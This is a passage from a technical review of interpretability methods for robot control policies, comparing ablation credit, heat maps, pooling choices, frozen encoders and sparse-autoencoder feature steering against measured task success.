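| Shapley credit for success | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| One block replaced at a time | 0.78 | 0.02 |
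| Immediate change in the action | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.28 | 0.005 |

The immediate change in the action was a clearly worse guide than the effect on success but much better than chance, so single-step credit is still useful for choosing what to test. Kim and Park also found that the rankings were fairly similar whether they replaced the inputs with grey, blurred or noisy versions, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between the types.

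In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases. Averaging a channel's credit over a whole run could hide a similar change, such as a cup channel mattering during the approach but not after the grasp.

Later inputs sometimes compensated for missing earlier ones. Among pairs of blocks that appeared to duplicate each other, the benefit of the later block rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. The arm could also succeed without returning to its original path, so distance from that path does not reliably indicate success. The experiments cover one policy in simulation and start from successful runs, so they do not show how well the method would explain failures.

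The same design works for features. Instead of replacing a camera, one would replace the cup channel's coordinate with values resampled from other frames, first only during the approach and then only during the grasp. On a real arm, it is more realistic to replace one block at a time. This method found blocks whose loss hurts performance nearly as well as the Shapley credits did, though it misses features that can substitute for each other.

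Even that takes more runs than most people expect. If success falls from 90% to 80% with 20 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 · 0.1 / 20 + 0.8 · 0.2 / 20) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points, which is more than the drop itself. With 200 runs per condition it would be 3.5 points. Starting each pair of runs from the same arrangement of objects can reduce the noise, and recording the type of failure, as the CoinRun researchers did, may reveal a specific effect before the overall success rate does.

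## What heat maps and features have shown on robots

People will probably trust a robot more if its heat map covers the cup and the gripper than if it covers the wall. Heat maps seem to be a better guide to success in changed scenes, such as a table with a new cloth and an extra object, than to success in familiar ones, but the evidence is thinner than the number of published heat maps suggests. Six of the manipulation studies below show heat maps of a policy or its backbone. Five of them offer only selected examples, and one measures the maps and compares the measurements with success rates.

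### Steering networks in 2017

The question first came up for cars. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) describes PilotNet, the later name of the NVIDIA system whose activation maps traced the outline of an unpaved road. To highlight what the paper calls salient objects, a program averages the activation maps in each layer. Starting with the deepest layer's average, it enlarges the map, multiplies it by the average of the layer below, and repeats this down to the image. Because the method uses no gradients, it shows where many channels respond strongly but not how those responses affect the steering. It ran fast enough for the test car's own computer and had nearly pixel-level resolution.

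NVIDIA's researchers also tested the highlighted regions by shifting only those regions sideways. The steering angle changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the rest of the image. Shifting part of an image creates edges that don't appear on real roads, but this is still a more direct check than most later robot studies made.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built the highlighting into the network. An attention layer first marks regions that might influence the steering, and a second step keeps only those that do. Adding the attention layer did not make the steering worse on three datasets totaling 16 hours of driving.

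### Sharper maps and higher success

The best case for a link between tidy maps and good performance on a robot arm comes from the 2026 comparison of pooling methods by Chen and colleagues. They trained policies that differed only in how they reduced the last activation maps of a ResNet-18. The simulated tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. Each policy generated its actions by diffusion or by one of two related methods, flow matching and MeanFlow, that need fewer steps. The table gives success rates averaged over the three tasks and three training runs:

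| Pooling | Diffusion | Flow matching | MeanFlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial softmax | 89.7% | 88.7% | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| Average | 70.9% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 81.1% |
| Maximum | 68.4% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| None (flattened) | 68.2% | 78.2% | 65.8% | 70.7% |

The policies with spatial softmax also had the most localised heat maps, concentrated on the objects, while the other maps were more diffuse or less consistent. Chen and colleagues take the two results as a sign that localised responses go with better manipulation. But they did not score the maps, so we can't check whether a sharper map goes with a larger gain. The gain of spatial softmax over average pooling is 18.8 percentage points with diffusion but only 2.7 with flow matching.

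Spatial softmax may also produce sharp heat maps even when the policy fails, because cells with little softmax weight have almost no gradient and so nearly vanish from gradient-based maps. Average pooling doesn't have this effect.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much a heat map can leave out. In both training and testing, they shuffled the order of the points that the spatial softmax passes to the head, keeping each point's two coordinates together. The order presumably kept changing, since the head could have learned a fixed new order. The head still received every location, so a picture of the points would look the same, but the order no longer identified which feature each location belonged to. Average success fell from 90.0% to 33.0%. The policies still lifted the cube in 69% of runs but moved the can in only 2.3%.

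The ranking reversed on ToolHang, a delicate task in which the arm has to grasp, align, insert and hang parts. With 84-pixel images, spatial softmax succeeded in 4.7% of runs, against 7.3% for average pooling, 8.0% for maximum pooling and 8.7% for flattening. The gap between the best and worst is 4 points, with a standard error of about 3 if each figure comes from 150 runs, as in the paper's main comparison, so the order is uncertain. But spatial softmax no longer had the large advantage it showed on the easier tasks.

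Chen and colleagues blame the coarse last layer, and their encoder, PRISM, takes coordinates from several stages of the ResNet. It raised success on ToolHang from 5.0% to 13.4%, averaged over two kinds of policy. Its heat maps cover the arm, the tool and the places where they meet. On a real Franka arm, however, PRISM and the ordinary encoder both had 70% success at stacking a cube and 80% at picking up a key. Those tasks need less precision, which may be why PRISM made no difference.

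### Encoders that never met the robot

Many robots use an encoder, a vision network that someone else trained on photographs or videos, and leave its weights frozen. Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025), in *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, compared 23 of them on more than 50,000 simulated and real frames of an arm building a small table. They wanted to predict which encoders would let a policy trained in simulation work on a real robot, and gave each encoder two scores:

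action score = 1 − mean squared error of a linear prediction of the robot's action

domain invariance score = 1 − ‖μ_real − μ_sim‖ / √d

Here μ_real and μ_sim are the encoder's average outputs for real and simulated frames, after rescaling, and d is the number of dimensions. A high second score means that these averages are similar.

Encoders trained on manipulation data generally had higher action scores, and convolutional networks generally had higher invariance scores than transformers. Size made no consistent difference. The best encoder overall was MCR, a convolutional network trained on robot manipulation, and the worst was DINOv2-B, a general-purpose transformer. Yardi and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for both. MCR's maps were sharply focused on the gripper and the objects in both simulated and real frames, while DINOv2-B's had no clear focus.

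The maps are consistent with the scores, but they cover only two of the 23 encoders, and those two differ in architecture as well as quality. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional layers, so some of the blur may come from applying it to a transformer. Yardi and colleagues present the maps only as supporting evidence and note that such maps are noisy. They ran no policy on a robot, so the study links good-looking maps to good offline scores but does not show whether either leads to success on a robot.

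### Attention that predicts robustness

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, measured where their networks' attention fell. They froze seven ResNet-50 encoders and seven vision transformers, and trained small policies on ten simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each. They then changed the lighting or the texture of the table.

Their method replaces ordinary pooling with a learned query q, a list of numbers that training adjusts until it picks out useful parts of the image. For the transformers, each image patch i gets a weight

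w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_j / √d)

and the head receives Σ w_i · v_i, where k_i and v_i are two learned projections of the patch's features and d is the length of k_i. The weights resemble those of a spatial softmax, but they average the features themselves instead of the coordinates. For the ResNets, the method weighs channels instead of patches, and the measurements of attention cover only the transformers.

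In familiar scenes, the new pooling raised average success only slightly, from 63.1% with the encoder's standard output to 66.4%. In changed scenes, it gave the best results for most encoders and tripled the success rate for some.

Tsagkas and colleagues used frames from the demonstrations to compute how much of the attention fell on the robot arm and the objects it had to handle. This share had a correlation of 0.81 with success in the changed scenes. This is useful because the owner of a policy can compute the share before the scene changes.

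A second measure did slightly better without using the objects' positions at all. It was the entropy of the attention:

H = −Σ w_i log w_i

Attention spread evenly over 196 patches has an entropy of 5.3, and attention divided equally among four patches has an entropy of 1.4. Entropy's correlation with success was −0.87, so narrower attention went with more robust policies. But entropy does not depend on where attention falls, so four patches on a lemon give the same value as four on the cup. The two measures may have varied together here, and the study cannot separate the benefit of attending to the right things from that of attending to few things. Both correlations rest on only seven transformers, with and without the new pooling.

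The real-robot results point the same way. A small arm had to put a box into a can, with up to seven everyday objects added as distractors in the harder condition. Each figure comes from 20 runs, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it:

| Pooling | Familiar scene | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Learned attention | 85.0% | 75.0% |

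In the selected heat maps, the standard encoder attends to all the recognisable objects, while the learned attention stays mostly on the relevant ones. Tests in the familiar scene alone would have given no reason to prefer the policy with learned attention.

In this study, spatial softmax helped slightly in familiar scenes, but in changed scenes it did worse than the standard output for 11 of the 14 encoders. This doesn't contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, who trained the backbone together with the softmax and compared the pooling methods in familiar scenes. A frozen channel can't be trained to ignore a new object, and a strong response to that object pulls the coordinate towards it. Localised heat maps in familiar scenes therefore don't guarantee robustness to distractors.

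### Success with credit in the wrong places

Kim and Choi found policies that succeeded even though their heat maps were bright in places that seemed irrelevant. They studied a network like the one used on the PR2, testing it on three simulated tasks (reaching, inserting a peg and opening a door) and on reaching with a real Baxter robot. They made the heat maps with deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

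In the reaching task, most of the spatial softmax points lay on the target, but two points elsewhere in the image also had high relevance. In the peg task, a point on top of the desk also had high relevance. In the door task, the points on task-irrelevant features had higher relevance than the others. The simulated arm still completed all three tasks, and Kim and Choi concluded that success does not require referring to task-relevant image features.

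The maps do not fully support that conclusion. Bright irrelevant points show that a policy may also use other things, but not whether it could work without the relevant ones. Kim and Choi did not test this by deleting or moving the regions.

Fixed points in the background can also get credit without guiding the arm. Take the earlier policy for reaching a cup and add a coordinate for a lamp that stands at 0.6 in every training frame:

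speed = 0.8 · (cup − gripper) + 0.5 · lamp − 0.3

The last two terms cancel, so this policy behaves exactly like the old one. The lamp's credit is 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 in every frame with a zero baseline, and zero with the training average as the baseline. But if someone moves the lamp to 0.2, the arm slows down by 0.2. Such a policy would have an odd heat map, succeed in every familiar scene and fail when the room changed. Kim and Choi trained each simulated policy under only four conditions and tested no new backgrounds, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

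Kim and Choi's measurements over time are more informative than the maps. The image accounted for about 20% of the total relevance in simulated reaching, 60% in peg insertion, 30% in door opening and 35% on the Baxter. The rest went to the arm's positions and velocities. In all four tasks, the image's share started high and then fell, while the share of the joint positions rose. When Kim and Choi moved the target during a run, the relevance of the joint positions dropped suddenly and the relevance of the image rose. The policy apparently uses the camera to find out where to go and then relies more on the arm's own readings. A heat map from late in a run may therefore look poor because the policy is using the image less by then.

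### Odd maps in the more robust policies

In Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, heat maps are a training tool. The method, RoboSaGA, blends each training image with an unrelated picture, mostly where the heat map is dark:

new image = s · image + (1 − s) · unrelated picture

where s is the heat map's value at each pixel, capped at 0.8. The policy thus learns to act correctly while its surroundings change, and the pixels that matter to it stay mostly intact.

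Zhuang and colleagues measured how far success in changed scenes fell below that of an ordinary policy in familiar ones. The ordinary policies trained only with random cropping. Averaged over new backgrounds and distractors, the drops in percentage points were:

| Training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 60 | 71 |
| Unrelated pictures blended in evenly | 24 | 18 |
| Blending guided by heat maps | 14 | 5 |

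The heat maps can improve the policy's training because they contain enough information about what it needs. Most of the benefit, though, comes from simply blending in pictures. In simulation, blending them in evenly removed 36 points, compared with 46 for the full method.

The maps often looked wrong. In one policy that fits a nut over a peg, the bright region moved away from the nut as the arm lifted it. During insertion, the front camera's map missed the nut and the peg, although the hand camera's map covered the peg and the hole. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a policy with several cameras, joint readings and a memory of earlier frames doesn't need to get everything from one image.

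They also compared three kinds of policy on a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. The simplest policy used only the current frame, and its maps were the easiest to interpret. The other two, a recurrent network and a diffusion policy, also used earlier frames, and their maps sometimes highlighted things that seem trivial to a person. Their success rates show the opposite order:

| Policy | Familiar scenes, cropping | New backgrounds, cropping | New backgrounds, guided blending |
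|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 49% | 0% | 5% |
| Recurrent | 61% | 0% | 20% |
| Diffusion | 91% | 0% | 58% |

This is a reason not to judge robustness by how sensible a map looks, but it isn't evidence that odd maps help. The three policies differ in memory, how they generate actions and how well they do the task. With cropping alone, none of them coped with new backgrounds, whatever their maps looked like. The comparison of maps also rests on three selected examples.

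The real robot's task was to put a toy into a cup. After guided training, the diffusion policy had the largest drop between unchanged and changed scenes, from 100% success to about 85%. The policy that used only the current frame rose from 70% to about 78%. With 20 runs per condition, the difference between 85% and 78% is too small to rank the two policies.

Zhuang and colleagues used the backbone's output features, rather than the action, as the target for their FullGrad maps. A region can therefore be bright because it excites a feature that the head ignores. Some of the odd maps might look more sensible if the action were the target.

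### Backbones that take part in the decision

A map of the backbone alone can still reflect the task, because training with the robot's actions changes what the backbone detects. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* by swapping backbones between tasks with similar images but different actions. In one pair, a simulated arm reaches for a mug in one task and a box of spam in the other, and both objects are always on the table. If the backbone only represents the scene, a backbone from the mug task should work equally well for the spam task.

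For each pair, they took the backbone from the first task, froze it and trained a new head on the second task. They compared the result with a policy whose backbone and head had trained together on the second task:

| Second task | Head | Backbone trained on this task | Frozen backbone from the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling nuts | Simple | 35% | 5% |
| Assembling nuts | Diffusion | 54% | 35% |
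| Picking and placing, simulated | Simple | 12% | 1% |
| Picking and placing, simulated | Diffusion | 36% | 10% |
| Picking and placing, real | Simple | 70% | 0% |
| Picking and placing, real | Diffusion | 100% | 0% |

The backbones are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues conclude that a backbone contributes to the decision when it is trained together with the head. However, the borrowed backbone is both frozen and trained on a different task, and either could reduce performance. Freezing a backbone from the same task and training a new head for it would show how much of the drop in performance comes from freezing.

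The heat maps support their interpretation. Given the same picture, the backbone trained on the spam task responds mainly to the spam, and the one trained on the mug task responds mainly to the mugs. The images and the architecture are identical, so the difference must come from training. The pair is therefore more convincing than a single map over the right object, although Wang and colleagues, too, show examples without scoring them.

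They also compared four frozen encoders from other sources with backbones trained on the task, and reported an average performance gap of 42%. The best of the four was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, whose maps covered most of the large objects in the scene. It may have done well because it keeps a lot of information without favouring any one object. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap. With a simple head, frozen encoders averaged 0.26 over three tasks, fine-tuned encoders 0.61, and backbones trained from scratch 0.68.

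Together with the results on attentive pooling, this suggests that a policy has to select the relevant parts of the scene at some stage. A backbone trained on the task can do this, but if the encoder is frozen, the layers after it have to. Feature labels from one policy may therefore not fit another, even if both robots work at the same table.

### Training towards the right objects

All the comparisons so far leave open whether a focus on relevant objects causes better performance or only accompanies it. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, come closer to an answer by imposing the focus in training. A model that processes images and text picks out the important objects in each demonstration, and a program turns their positions into a target map g with values from 0 to 1. The policy then minimises

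loss = imitation error + λ · ‖(1 − g) · ψ²‖

where ψ stands for the activations of the last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Strong activations cost nothing on an important object and a lot far away from one.

In a driving simulator, the penalty raised the driving score from 47.8 to 62.4 on routes from the training set and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new routes. The real-robot test used a WidowX arm, with ten runs per condition. In the versions with distractors, irrelevant objects stood in the background:

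| Task | Ordinary training | With target maps |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift a carrot, distractors | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pull a pot | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pull a pot, distractors | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

This is the most direct evidence that focusing on relevant objects helps. Unlike in the attentive pooling study, some of the gains appear in familiar scenes. But the full version of the target maps also includes the objects' positions in the previous four frames, with older positions fainter and more blurred. Without these earlier positions, the driving score on familiar routes was 49.8, hardly better than with no penalty. Training with target maps centred on the wrong objects would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right ones.

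The penalty acts on activations, not attributions. It discourages the backbone from responding to a lemon even if the head would have ignored it. Because receptive fields are wide, it also can't fully stop information about the lemon from reaching the head. Gong and colleagues judge the method by driving scores and completed tasks, so it remains unknown whether the trained policies' attribution maps also moved onto the right objects.

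### Robots with vision-language-action models

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which are transformers that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. Researchers often study these models' features with sparse autoencoders. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, judged 95 of 120 sampled features from two such models interpretable. But when a model was fine-tuned on a small dataset, a classifier based on 30 hand-labelled features counted 98% of the features in one layer as memorised, meaning specific to particular episodes or scenes. The figure was 95% after fine-tuning on a more varied dataset. Much of the procedure for convolutional backbones still applies to these models, including ranking recorded frames by activation, checking that the examples come from many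 scenes, and intervening to see whether the robot's behaviour changes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* tests whether a model uses a feature by holding its activation at a high value while the model runs. Swann and colleagues instead added the feature's direction to the layer's activations. When they did this with a feature that normally responds when the gripper is above an object, the arm hovered there and did not grasp. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with single neurons, which requires no extra training data. They found that activating groups related to "fast" moved a simulated arm 28% farther on average than activating groups related to "slow". Cropping examples to a receptive field does not work for these models, because attention can bring information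 from any part of the image to any position. The calculations for spatial softmax don't apply either, since these models pass whole feature vectors to the action output instead of coordinates.
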